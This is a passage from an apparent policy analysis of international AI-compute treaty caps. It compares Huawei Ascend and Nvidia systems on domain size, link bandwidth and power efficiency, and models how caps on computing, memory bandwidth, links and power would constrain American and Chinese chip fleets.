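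*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) shows why the domain stops at 384 chips. Each server holds eight 910Cs and has one link to every switch chip in the second layer. Those switch chips have 48 ports each, and the system has 48 servers, so every port is in use. A 49th server would require switch chips with more ports or a third layer of switches.

The Atlas 950's network has more layers and is no longer non-blocking. Its racks hold 64 chips each, 16 racks make a pod of 1,024, and a further layer of switches can join eight pods into a domain of 8,192. Each chip can send 1 TB/s into the network, but a message to a distant chip travels over links that many other chips share. Epoch AI notes that Huawei doesn't publish the system's bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the chips can send data to the other half. Without it, outsiders can't tell how much of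 the 1 TB/s a chip could use for traffic across the whole system.

Google builds domains on a similar scale in a different way. Its Ironwood pods connect 9,216 TPUs in a three-dimensional grid of 64-chip cubes joined by optical switches. As in Huawei's hierarchy, performance depends on where in the pod the software places the work.

| Domain | Chips | Link speed per chip, one way | Computing power in FP4 |
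|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia rack, B300 | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | 972 PFLOP/s |
| Nvidia rack, Rubin | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | 2,520 PFLOP/s |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB/s | 300 PFLOP/s (FP16) |
| Huawei Atlas 950, as shown in July 2026 | 1,024 | 1.0 TB/s | 2,048 PFLOP/s |
| Huawei Atlas 950, largest announced | 8,192 | 1.0 TB/s | 16,384 PFLOP/s |
| Huawei Atlas 960E | up to 4,096 | 1.1 TB/s | 16,384 PFLOP/s |
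| Google Ironwood pod | 9,216 | not listed | not listed |

### What Huawei has built so far

The 8,192-chip Atlas 950 may exist only as a design. Huawei says the Atlas 950 is in large-scale commercial use, but the system it showed in July 2026 had 1,024 accelerator cards, and Tom's Hardware could not find the larger version on the company's website. Xinhua's *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026), a Korean-language report from China's state news agency, gives 1,024 as the existing maximum.

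Accounts of the next generation conflict too. In 2025 Huawei said that the Atlas 960 would join 15,488 chips. The version it launched in September 2026, the Atlas 960E, scales to 4,096, according to Huawei (2026). But *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) still refers to clusters of 15,488 chips, with 120,000 PFLOP/s. A Russian trade report, *Представлен гигантский кластер Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD* (2026), puts 15,488 chips in 220 racks but also says that one SuperPoD joins up to 4,000 processors. Some of the conflict may arise because the figures describe two different products. A cluster of 15,488 960PR chips, at 8 PFLOP/s each in FP4, would provide about 120,000 PFLOP/s, while the 960E's total matches 4,096 960DT chips at 4 PFLOP/s each.

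The older CloudMatrix is the one that Chinese companies use in large numbers. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports Huawei's claim to have deployed more than 1,000 supernodes (its word for these domains) with 910Cs. NDTV Profit's *Huawei Steps Up AI Chip Race With 11 New Chips* gives the same number for the Atlas 950, which seems unlikely for a system that new. If each has 384 chips, these supernodes contain over a third of the 910Cs that China will have by the end of 2026. A strict limit on domain size would therefore affect a large part of the present Chinese fleet, even if Huawei never builds a domain of 8,192 chips.

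### How well large domains work

On paper, the CloudMatrix beats the first Blackwell version of Nvidia's rack. It has over five times as many chips, each about a third as fast, which gives it almost twice the FP16 computing power, 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth. But in the training runs described earlier, Sun and colleagues' 384 Ascend 910Cs, as many as a CloudMatrix holds, reached about the same share of peak speed as Reflection AI's B300s in domains of 72. One small run can't show whether a bigger domain helps, but it gives no sign of a large gain.

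The case for large domains is stronger for running mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. Spreading the experts over hundreds of chips leaves each chip with fewer to hold and run, but the chips must then exchange many tiny messages. Huawei says 96% of them are two bytes long, so speed depends mostly on how many messages a chip can handle per second. Epoch AI therefore thinks this work suits Huawei's designs, if the software can keep most of the traffic local. A limit on domain size would slow this work, but a cap in TB/s might hardly slow it.

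Keeping traffic local is difficult. *StrataCL* (2026), which presents a communication library for these systems, describes three levels inside a CloudMatrix alone: two dies in each chip package, eight chips in each server, and the links between servers. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) adds that the machine has three separate networks. The larger design in *UB-Mesh* (2025) is more complicated because every chip also works as a router. To use all of its bandwidth, the system must send some data by longer routes without messages permanently blocking one another.

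Huawei claims that the Atlas 960 trains a model of 10 trillion weights 2.3 times as fast as the Atlas 950 and runs it 2.5 times as fast. NDTV Profit, which relays the figures from the South China Morning Post, doesn't give the sizes of the two systems. If Huawei compared equal numbers of chips, most of the gain comes from the 960's doubled computing power. If it compared 4,096 chips with the 1,024 it showed in July, the new system has eight times the peak FP8 speed but trains only 2.3 times as fast.

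Huawei has also tried to make large optical domains more reliable. The 960E converts signals to light a few centimetres from the chip, using 5,500 optical engines where an ordinary design would need 48,000 transceivers. Huawei says this doubles the time between faults and keeps the system available 99.8% of the time, which means about 17 hours of downtime a year, but no customer has yet had the machine long enough to check these figures.

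### A limit on each chip's speed

If a treaty limited every chip to 1.2 TB/s of one-way link speed, the B300 would pass, as would every Ascend up to the 960 series, which runs at 1.1 TB/s. Rubin would exceed the limit, but no Huawei chip would until the 970 arrives in 2028 with 2.2 TB/s. A limit of 1.0 TB/s would also rule out the 960s, which would exceed it by only a tenth.

Nvidia could comply by slowing Rubin's links. A Rubin at 1.2 TB/s would have a third less link speed than Nvidia designed it for, and half as much link speed per unit of FP4 computing power as a B300. Jobs that fit on one chip would barely slow down, but a large model spread over the whole rack would slow down more because its chips would wait longer for data from one another.

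American companies could respond to this cap, as they could to a per-chip cap on computing power, by using more chips, connected at the permitted speed. Nvidia is already moving that way with its planned 576-chip system.

### A limit on chips per domain

A limit of 72 linked chips would not affect Nvidia's or AMD's racks, and it would force Chinese owners to split every CloudMatrix into at least six parts. They could keep every chip, but traffic between the parts would move to a slower network. Huawei's competitors in China would face the same problem, since almost every major computing vendor at Shanghai's AI conference in July, including Sugon and Lenovo, showed a supernode, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026).

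Google would be the main American loser, because its TPUs made up roughly a quarter of the American fleet at the end of 2025. The limit would set Google's interests against those of companies that buy from Nvidia. Raising the limit to 576 chips would allow Nvidia's 2028 system and the CloudMatrix, but the 1,024-chip Atlas 950 and Google's pods would still exceed it.

A cap on the number of chips also ignores how powerful each chip is. China would need 486 of its 950DTs to match the FP4 computing power of 72 B300s, and 1,260 to match 72 Rubins. If the treaty instead limited each domain to the computing power of one Rubin rack, 2,520 PFLOP/s in FP4, it would allow the Atlas 950 that Huawei showed in July, which has 2,048 PFLOP/s. An Ironwood pod would still exceed the limit unless each TPU did less than 0.27 PFLOP/s, about a seventh of an H100's FP8 speed.

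Negotiators would still have to define a domain. If they defined it as a group of chips that can all exchange data at full speed at once, the CloudMatrix would count as 384 chips. The chips in a full Atlas 950 or a Google pod can't all do this, so those systems would count as many small domains and could grow without limit. China's oldest supernodes would then break the rule while its newest and largest complied. A better definition might cover all the chips that any one chip can reach above some minimum speed. To apply it, inspectors would need the actual speeds between pairs of chips, which Huawei hasn't published either.

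### A limit on total link bandwidth

A national cap on total link bandwidth constrains Huawei, as in the earlier example with fleets of identical chips. The table shows how many of each chip it takes to match the FP4 computing power of a full Atlas 950.

| Chip | Number needed | Total link speed, one way |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | 8,192 | 8,192 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | 4,096 | 4,506 TB/s |
| Ascend 960PR | 2,048 | 2,253 TB/s |
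| Nvidia B300 | 1,214 | 1,092 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | 468 | 842 TB/s |

Huawei plans to raise its chips' computing power much faster than their link speed, which would narrow the 7.5-fold gap between the 950s and the B300s. By late 2027, a fleet of 960PRs would use only about twice as much link bandwidth as the B300s. By waiting, China would therefore get much of what it might otherwise demand in a higher cap.

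China could fairly object that 8,192 TB/s is what the chips can put into the network, which may be far more than the shared links can carry. TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026* gives the system's bandwidth as 16.3 PB/s, which is the same total counted in both directions. Bisection bandwidth would be a fairer measure, but Huawei would have to disclose it and let inspectors test it.

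Inspectors could not rely on counting parts. The Atlas 960E's 5,500 optical engines carry slightly more data in total than the 48,000 transceivers they replace, so a cap on the number of optical modules would have permitted nearly nine times as many of the new machines as of the old ones. It would also not cover the copper links inside Nvidia's racks.

### A limit on traffic leaving a small group

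The last definition comes from research on how governments could verify an AI agreement. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes fixing chips into pods with fast links inside and very slow links to everything outside. As in the MIRI drafts, the aim is to permit inference but not large training runs. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without seeing anyone's data or code.

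Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculated how much more data training sends between pods than inference does, using Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. They assumed pods of 128 H100s, the size Meta mostly used in training. After each 6.2-second training step, a pod sends out a correction for every weight and receives the averaged corrections back. At 16 bits per correction, that is about 810 GB in each direction, or an average of 131 GB/s.

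A pod that only runs the model receives prompts and sends answers. Meta's published speeds imply that 128 H100s could read about 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, that takes 85 KB/s of bandwidth, roughly 1.5 million times less than training needs.

Scher and Thiergart then allowed for a cheater who uses the best methods for training across slow connections. One method had matched ordinary training on a model of 150 million weights while its pods exchanged updates only once every 500 steps. Another had compressed the updates 117-fold. They assumed that a cheater could combine a hundredfold reduction in how often updates are sent with a hundredfold reduction in their size, which cut the training requirement to 13 MB/s. They proposed a limit of 125 KB/s, which is enough for prompts and answers but would make even this improved training about a hundred times slower. They call the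 figures illustrative and the allowance for better methods a large source of error.

Cheaters could also split the model itself among the pods, with each pod running a few layers and passing its results to the next. This sends less data than exchanging corrections. But even with hundredfold compression, the paper estimates that the pods could process only about 1,250 tokens per second under the limit, compared with 2.6 million in Meta's training run.

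How the treaty sizes the pods determines whom such a limit hurts. The table assumes 128 chips of each type and a model with 10 trillion weights in FP8, which fill 10 TB. The last column shows how long one isolated pod would take to use 10^24 FLOP, the most the MIRI drafts allow for a training run, at 20% of its chips' FP8 peak.

| 128 chips | Total memory | Left for users' caches | Days to reach 10^24 FLOP |
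|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT (144 GB) | 18.4 TB | 8.4 TB | 450 |
| Ascend 960DT | 36.9 TB | 26.9 TB | 230 |
| Nvidia H100 | 10.2 TB | 0.2 TB | 230 |
| Nvidia B300 | 36.9 TB | 26.9 TB | 100 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 36.9 TB | 26.9 TB | 26 |

With pods of 128 chips, Chinese owners of 950DTs could serve about a third as many users per pod as American owners of B300s or Rubins. They would also need well over a year to break the training limit inside one pod, while an owner of Rubins could do it in less than a month. Because that training would send nothing outside the pod, the limit on links would no longer prevent it on the American side.

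Negotiators could fix that by defining the pod as 128 H100-equivalents, but that would reverse the advantage. An American pod would shrink to 14 Rubins with 4 TB of memory, too little for the 10 TB model. A Chinese pod would have about 250 of the 950DTs, with 36 TB. Chinese companies could keep running the largest models, while American ones would have to use slower chips or smaller models. Scher and Thiergart mention using very small pods to stop a country from running large models at all. In their example, Llama 3.1 in a 16-bit format doesn't fit on a server with eight H100s.

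### The researchers' doubts

Scher and Thiergart call link limits especially promising and think governments could have them working in under two years. But they are unsure how long the limits would keep working, because developers keep finding ways to train with less communication. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume, to be safe, that training spread over many data centres will lose almost no efficiency, and conclude that inspectors must watch small sites as well as large ones. If they are right, a limit on links would have to be very tight to add much.

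The limit also needs exceptions. At 125 KB/s, loading Llama 3.1 into a pod would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a switch that briefly restores full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. An owner could use those openings to synchronise a hidden training run, but between openings its pods would have to work alone for about 28,000 steps at Llama's pace, 56 times as many as in the 150-million-weight experiment. Pods that generate images or video would need more bandwidth than pods that generate text, and Scher and Thiergart are unsure how to handle them. Owners could also hide a radio link. A connection of 500 Mb/s, about what a 5G phone gets, might be enough for distributed training, so each pod might need a metal enclosure to block signals.

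A change in training methods could matter more. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models use much of their computing to generate answers. A developer could generate those answers in thousands of isolated pods that send out only text, then update the weights in one place. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that link limits might not slow such training much.

These limits are easy to undo. Scher and Thiergart see this as partly an advantage, because governments could relax the limits if large training runs became safe, and countries might be more willing to sign a treaty they could leave. But a government that left would already have the chips and could reconnect them by changing the network equipment.

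## Set the cap on electric power

If a treaty gave the United States and China the same number of gigawatts for AI, American owners would have to switch off chips first, because their fleet is so much larger. But once both countries were using their full allowance, the American fleet would have roughly ten times the computing power of the Chinese fleet, because Nvidia's newest systems use far less electricity per operation. At present, some American developers are waiting for grid connections, while Chinese developers have electricity but are short of chips.

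### Energy per operation

The best-known comparison is a generation old. In April 2025 Patel and colleagues compared Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 with Nvidia's GB200 rack, an early Blackwell system. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* lists their estimates of 559 kW for 300 PFLOP/s in FP16 for the CloudMatrix and 145 kW for 180 PFLOP/s for the GB200 rack. By these figures, the CloudMatrix drew 3.9 times the power and used 2.3 times as much energy per operation. The article by Patel and colleagues now gives ratios of 4.1 and 2.5. The gap was narrower for memory, where the CloudMatrix used 1.8 times as much power per TB/s of bandwidth and 1.1 times as much per terabyte of capacity.

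Huawei has since published a specification for the Atlas 950, giving about 100 kW for a cabinet of 64 Ascend 950DTs. The cabinet does 31.1 PFLOP/s in FP16, 58.8 in FP8 and 114.1 in FP4. The table compares it with Nvidia's current racks. Nvidia estimates the B300 rack's peak load at 136 kW. The 240 kW for the Rubin rack comes from Computer Weekly's *Huge grid and heat challenges ahead as Nvidia set for 1MW rack*.

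| System | Power, kW | kW per PFLOP/s, FP16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 (910C) | 559 | 1.9 | 1.9 (runs in FP16) | 1.9 (runs in FP16) |
| Atlas 950 cabinet (950DT) | ~100 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 0.88 |
| Nvidia rack, B300 | 136 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Nvidia rack, Rubin | ~240 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The Atlas 950 uses about 70% more energy than the CloudMatrix per FP16 operation. It uses slightly less in FP8 and half as much in FP4, so nearly all of Huawei's gain comes from shorter number formats. Nvidia's gains have been larger. The B300 rack is four times as efficient as the Atlas 950 in FP8 and six times as efficient in FP4, and the Rubin rack is about nine times as efficient in both.

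These figures could be unfair to either company. Huawei's 100 kW may be the most the cabinet can draw, and normal loads may be well below it. But the figure leaves out the switch cabinets, which the CloudMatrix estimate includes. Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* counts 32 of them for every 128 compute cabinets in the full system. If each drew as much as a compute cabinet, which is unlikely, the Atlas 950 would need 25% more power than the table shows.

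Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia is a rough check on the older figure. A CloudMatrix works out at 1.8 kW per H100-equivalent, and the site also runs the older 910B.

Huawei has not announced the Atlas 960E's total power draw, but it says the system's optical engines save over 550 kW across its 4,096 chips compared with ordinary modules, or 134 W per chip. An Atlas 950 cabinet draws about 1.6 kW per chip, so the saving would be roughly 9% if the 960 needs no more power than the 950, and half that if it needs twice as much. Huawei also claims that its optical module uses around 60% less power than conventional ones, according to Devtelecoms' *Huawei believes NPO is the optimal choice*. If both claims hold, conventional optics would draw about 900 kW, and the new ones draw more than 350 kW.

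The larger question is how much power the 960's processors need. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 950 and the 960 with the same process, so Huawei will have to double the chip's speed mostly by adding silicon. Twice as much silicon, made the same way and run at the same clock speed, draws about twice the power.

### Nvidia's claims for Rubin

Epoch AI attributes to Nvidia the claim that Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell. The claim rests on a test in which the cloud company CoreWeave ran DeepSeek's R1 model on a pre-production Rubin rack. Nvidia's own headline figure from the same test is higher, at 10 times as many tokens per megawatt.

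Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, traced the tenfold gain to a comparison between Rubin and a GB200 rack running 2025 software, at 150 tokens per second per user. Against a B300 rack with July 2026 software, Rubin does about twice as well up to 100 tokens per second and four times as well at 200. At 300 it does 5.4 times as well, mainly because the B300 rack can serve very few users at that speed. Ibarra and colleagues haven't verified CoreWeave's measurements, and they expect Rubin to improve as its software matures.

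In *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, Nvidia has since claimed up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt for AI agents, which work through very long texts. IT Brief reports that SemiAnalysis has yet to review those results.

On peak ratings, a Rubin rack does only 1.5 times as much FP4 arithmetic per watt as a B300 rack, and 2.2 times as much FP8 arithmetic. The rest of the gain in the tests must come from software and from faster memory and links. A power cap would therefore loosen faster for a company that runs models for users than the PFLOP/s figures suggest.

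### What one gigawatt buys

A comparison of whole sites must include the power used for cooling. Huawei Cloud says its newest liquid-cooled data centres use 1.1 watts in total for each watt that reaches the computers, according to Rocking Robots' *Huawei outlines AI strategy at Huawei Connect 2025* (2025). The table applies that ratio to both countries' chips except the H100, for which it uses the earlier figure of 1.4 kW including cooling.

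Rubin has two figures. The lower one is based on the 240 kW rack. The higher one comes from Nvidia's plan for 40,000 Rubins on 100 MW, which would deliver up to 1.4 million PFLOP/s in FP4 in training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach* (2026). Tom's Hardware thinks Nvidia estimated that performance rather than measuring it.

| One gigawatt of site power | Chips | FP8, million PFLOP/s | FP4, million PFLOP/s |
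|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 620,000 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Ascend 950DT | 580,000 | 0.53 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 710,000 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Nvidia B300 | 480,000 | 2.2 | 6.5 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 270,000–400,000 | 4.8–7.0 | 9.5–14 |
| 2028: Ascend 960DT | 290,000–580,000 | 0.6–1.2 | 1.2–2.3 |
| 2028: Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 270,000–400,000 | not published | 10–15 |

With a gigawatt, an American owner of Rubins now gets 9 to 13 times as much computing power as a Chinese owner of 950DTs. That is close to the present ratio between the two fleets, so an equal power cap, like an equal memory cap, would roughly preserve the gap if both countries reached the cap.

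The 2028 rows are much less certain. The 960DT's assumed power ranges from the same as the 950DT's to twice as much. The Rubin Ultra row combines Epoch AI's median guess of 38 PFLOP/s with the power that Rubin draws today. With those assumptions, the American advantage would be a factor of 4.5 to 13. Huawei's 960PR would have twice the 960DT's FP4 speed, which would halve the gap in that format if the two chips drew the same power. Two faster chips, Nvidia's Feynman and Huawei's Ascend 970, are also due in 2028, but the 970 will ship only at the end of the year.

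China's disadvantage is smaller in decode, which depends on memory bandwidth. A gigawatt of 950DTs can read 2.3 million TB/s from memory, and a gigawatt of B300s 3.9 million. A gigawatt of Rubins can read 6 to 9 million at Nvidia's original rating of 22 TB/s per chip, or 5 to 8 million at the revised 19.2 TB/s.

The H100 row shows that a gigawatt of these 2022 chips does 2.6 times as much FP8 arithmetic as a gigawatt of Huawei's newest Ascends. Under a power cap, China would get more computing per watt from H100s, or from the H200s that Washington has begun to license, than from Ascends. A treaty that capped power but not chip imports would therefore make American chips, whether smuggled or licensed, more attractive to Chinese buyers than they are now.

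### How much power each country can supply

Patel and colleagues argue that China's AI industry is short of chips but not power. They say China has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire American grid has, or about 7% of the American total each year, while the United States no longer builds capacity routinely. They see Huawei's optical network, which wastes power, as a sensible design for a country in that position.

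Electricity prices also give a Chinese buyer who wants more computing little reason to pay for efficiency. Tom's Hardware reported that electricity in some Chinese regions had fallen to $56 per megawatt-hour in 2025, from a national average of $90.70 in 2022. At $56, a gigawatt for a year costs about $490 million. The 580,000 Ascend 950DTs it could run would cost nearly $12 billion at the $20,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumes.

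The chips that Huawei makes in 2026 would need about 2.5 GW if they all draw as much power as the 950DT. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips would need 13 to 15 GW, assuming, as before, that a quarter of them are Rubins, though many will go to other countries. *华为在2026全联接大会发布昇腾960超节点，采用NPO技术* (杨, 2026) reports Huawei's claim that a single cluster of Ascend 960s could have up to a million chips. That cluster would draw 1.7 GW even if each chip needed no more power than a 950DT.

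In the United States, limited electricity supply is already slowing some projects. *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* (Saxena, 2026) describes a campus in Abilene, Texas, where the developer Crusoe built a 300 MW gas plant because the grid couldn't supply enough power in time. The first phase of the campus needs 1.2 GW. Other developers run sites entirely on electricity they generate themselves, or refit older buildings to use spare capacity.

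This evidence shows the direction of the contrast more clearly than its size. Abilene is one campus, and the comparison by Patel and colleagues is a year and a half old and covers total generating capacity, which doesn't show how long a data centre in Inner Mongolia waits for a connection. But the conclusion doesn't depend on a precise figure for China's spare capacity, because 2.5 GW a year is small compared with the generating capacity China adds each year.

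The amount of power that utilities can connect already limits American chip owners, so a cap would constrain them further only if it were set below that amount, and it would then do so immediately. In China, a power cap would be a new limit, but it would have no effect until chip supply had improved enough for the fleet to reach it.

### Chip ratings, metered load or a national total

The simplest definition is the total rated power of all accelerators. Inspectors could calculate this from a register of chips without visiting a power station. But Nvidia gives the B300 a range of 1,000 to 1,400 W, so a cap of 1 GW would permit 1 million of them at the lowest rating or about 714,000 at the highest. Huawei's roadmap gives no power ratings. This definition would also leave out switches, optical links and cooling. That would help Huawei, because its large domains depend on many optical connections.

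A second definition of the cap uses the load measured at each site's meter, which is usually lower than the equipment's rating. Nvidia's B300 rack is rated at 136 kW but draws 101 kW when running DeepSeek R1, with no loss of performance, according to Nvidia. In another Nvidia example, a 540 kW power budget planned for four racks could hold five. Under a metered cap, American owners could therefore gain computing power by managing their load better, as they already do to get around slow grid connections. They could also use less power for cooling. Nvidia says that chillers have taken as much as 40% of a site's power, and that Rubin can be cooled with water warm enough to make chillers unnecessary for most of the year. An owner who cut that 40% to Huawei Cloud's 9% could run about 50% more chips under the same cap.

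Metering has gaps as well. A chip that is switched off draws no power, so a country could stockpile idle chips and stay under the cap until it decided to leave the treaty. Meters would also have to cover electricity generated on site, because inspectors who read only the utility's connection at Abilene could miss up to 300 MW. Negotiators would have to choose whether to cap peak load or annual energy use. An annual allowance would let an owner run twice as many chips for half the year, which would suit a short, large training run.

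The third possibility is a national total, the sum of the metered load at all declared sites. Meters are in buildings, so this total counts chips by location. American companies could then build new data centres in Malaysia or Texas, depending on which had room under a cap. Counting by owner would prevent this, but inspectors would need access to meters in countries that had not signed.

National electricity statistics would be a poor substitute, because they don't separate AI from other computing and because small clusters use so little power. Sixteen H100s, the MIRI drafts' threshold for a declared site, need about 22 kW with cooling. Two Rubins exceed that threshold while using 5 to 7 kW.

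Negotiators could also limit the power of each rack. A limit of 120 kW would allow the cabinets of Huawei's Atlas 950 but ban Nvidia's racks, which Computer Weekly expects to reach 600 kW in 2027 and 1 MW with Feynman. Nvidia could spread its chips over more racks, but its copper links work only over short distances, so it would need the optical connections it has so far avoided between the 72 chips in a rack.

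### Why a fixed megawatt cap loosens

If the treaty allowed each country 10 GW, measured at the site, American companies would have to switch off between a quarter and a half of their load. The 14 million H100-equivalents they owned at the end of 2025 would need about 13 GW if they were all as efficient as B300s, and 20 GW if they were all H100s. China's fleet at the end of 2026 needs very roughly 5.5 to 7 GW, so it could keep growing at its present pace for a year or more.

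American owners could then replace their old chips. Ten gigawatts would run 2.7 to 4 million Rubins, which together could do 48 to 70 million PFLOP/s in FP8. That is about twice what the American fleet could do at the end of 2025, before the cap. Nvidia would need perhaps two or three years to make that many Rubins at its 2026 rate. After that, the cap would no longer reduce American computing power, even though nobody had broken or renegotiated it.

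China would gain much less over time. Ten gigawatts of 950DTs would do 5.3 million PFLOP/s in FP8, slightly less than the Chinese fleet does now with its mixture of Huawei and Nvidia chips. Even if the 960DT needs no more power than the 950DT, ten gigawatts of 960DTs would do only twice as much.

Negotiators could lower the cap as chips improve, but a schedule based on Nvidia's progress would hold the American fleet steady and shrink the Chinese one. If they halved the cap to 5 GW when Rubins became common, American owners could still have 24 to 35 million PFLOP/s, about what they had at the end of 2025. China, previously under the cap, would exceed it and have to switch off between a tenth and a quarter of its fleet.

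Negotiators could instead tie each country's reductions to the efficiency of its own newest chips. China would then keep a larger allowance as long as Huawei's chips stayed inefficient, and would lose some of it whenever Huawei improved them or Chinese companies bought better ones from Nvidia.

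## Test a full package of caps

When several caps apply at once, an owner who runs short of one allowance can buy chips that use less of it. A linear programme accounts for this substitution, which the formula for a single chip type leaves out. The programme finds the best number of each chip for a country to own when the goal and the limits are all simple sums.

### The linear programme

Suppose China owns *a* Ascend 950PRs and *b* Ascend 950DTs, and wants the most computing power in FP4. With illustrative caps, the problem is:

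- maximise 2a + 2b (computing power)
- computing: 2a + 2b ≤ 10 million PFLOP/s
- memory bandwidth: 1.6a + 4b ≤ 6 million TB/s
- links: a + b ≤ 1 million TB/s, one way
- power: 1.2a + 1.7b ≤ 1.5 million kW, or 1.5 GW

The American version has the same caps and uses the ratings of Nvidia's B300 and Rubin. If several fleets tie on computing power, the calculation picks the one with the most memory bandwidth, because more bandwidth speeds up decode. The computing and link caps come from the earlier example with identical chips. Doubling all four caps would double every fleet.

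| Chip | FP4, PFLOP/s | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | Links, TB/s one way | Site power, kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Ascend 950DT | 2 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Nvidia B300 | 15 | 8 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 35 | 19.2 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| For 2028: Ascend 960PR | 8 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| For 2028: Ascend 960DT | 4 | 9.6 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| For 2028: Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 38 | 31 | 1.8 | 3.7 |

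Two of Nvidia's figures differ from those used earlier. This section uses 15 PFLOP/s for the B300 instead of 13.5, because 15 is its rating in Nvidia's 72-chip rack, which is also the source of its power figure. For Rubin's links, it uses 1.5 TB/s one way, because Nvidia now lists 3 TB/s for both directions together. Older pages imply 1.8 TB/s one way.

The power figures are the least certain in the table. The 950DT's figure, which the earlier estimate for a gigawatt also used, comes from Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD* specification. Huawei's *Atlas 650E Server*, which holds eight of the chips, draws at most 14.5 kW, or 1.8 kW per chip, so 1.7 kW is about right. For the 950PR, TrendForce relays a rating of 600 W for the Atlas 350, a card built around the chip. The table doubles that to cover the rest of the site, following Epoch AI. It assumes that the 960s need twice as much power as the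 950s. The Rubin Ultra row uses Epoch AI's median guesses, with Rubin's figure for power.

The Chinese totals may also be slightly high. Huawei advertises 2 PFLOP/s in FP4 for its fastest 950PR, but the company's white paper, as Lockwood quotes it, lists 1.78, about a tenth less.

### Three packages with 2026 chips

China's best fleet can be worked out by hand. Both Ascend chips have the same computing power and link speed, so the link cap limits China to 1 million chips and 2 million PFLOP/s, whatever the mix. A million 950PRs would use 1.2 GW. Replacing a 950PR with a 950DT adds 0.5 kW, so the remaining 0.3 GW is enough to replace 600,000 of them. The best fleet has 400,000 of the 950PR and 600,000 of the 950DT.

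The best American fleet has no B300s. Per PFLOP/s, Rubin uses less link speed and less power than the B300 and has slightly more memory bandwidth.

The table compares this package of equal ceilings with two alternatives. One keeps only the ceiling of 10 million PFLOP/s. The other caps each country at the totals it will own at the end of 2026. The last four columns show how much of each allowance the best fleet uses.

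| Package and country | Best fleet | Binding cap | Computing, million PFLOP/s | Computing used | Memory bandwidth used | Links used | Power used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceilings, US | 286,000 Rubins | Computing | 10 | 100% | 91% | 43% | 70% |
| Equal ceilings, China | 400,000 950PRs and 600,000 950DTs | Links | 2 | 20% | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Computing alone, US | 286,000 Rubins | Computing | 10 | 100% | no cap | no cap | no cap |
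| Computing alone, China | 5 million 950DTs | Computing | 10 | 100% | no cap | no cap | no cap |
| Freeze, US | 2.1 million Rubins | Computing | 75 | 100% | 32% | 19% | 23% |
| Freeze, China | 2.5 million 950DTs | Links | 5 | 71% | 77% | 100% | 71% |

Under equal ceilings, the United States has five times China's computing power but only 1.8 times its memory bandwidth. China uses its whole electrical power allowance, but a larger allowance would not increase its computing power. Each extra kilowatt would instead let it replace two 950PRs with 950DTs and gain 4.8 TB/s of memory bandwidth.

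If one cap were removed, the others would still limit both fleets. Without the link cap, China would reach the power cap at 1.25 million 950PRs, a gain of 25%. Without the computing cap, American owners would gain about 12% before reaching the caps on memory bandwidth and power.

The ceiling on computing alone would leave the countries with very different fleets, though it looks like the most equal package. China's 5 million 950DTs would have 3.6 times the memory bandwidth of the American Rubins and nearly 12 times the link speed, and would draw eight times the power. At the rate Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026, 320,000 950DTs a year, China would need more than 15 years to build that fleet. Nvidia could fill the American allowance with about ten weeks of its estimated Rubin output for 2026.

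The freeze needs estimates of what each country owns.

| Frozen cap | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, million PFLOP/s | 75 | 7 |
| Memory bandwidth, million TB/s | 127 | 13 |
| Links, million TB/s | 17 | 2.5 |
| Power, GW | 35 | 6 |

The American column assumes 38 million H100-equivalents, each with an H100's FP8 speed, memory bandwidth and links, and a B300's efficiency. The computing figure is a lower bound because many newer chips are faster in FP4. The Chinese column adds up the 910Cs, the 950s, 1.5 million H20s and the median estimate of smuggled chips. It assumes an H20 matches an H100 in memory bandwidth and links.

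On the day of the freeze, neither country would have to remove anything. The Chinese result in the table describes a later date, when owners have replaced their Nvidia chips with Ascends. Those Ascends would use up the link allowance at 5 million PFLOP/s, short of China's frozen total of 7 million. That shortfall is uncertain because the link estimate leaves out the older 910Bs and some smaller makers' chips. If the true link total were 3.5 million TB/s, the shortfall would disappear.

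### The same packages in 2028

The 2028 run uses the same caps with different chips. China chooses between the two 960s, and the United States chooses between Rubin and Rubin Ultra. The ratings for the 960s come from the roadmap in Tom's Hardware.

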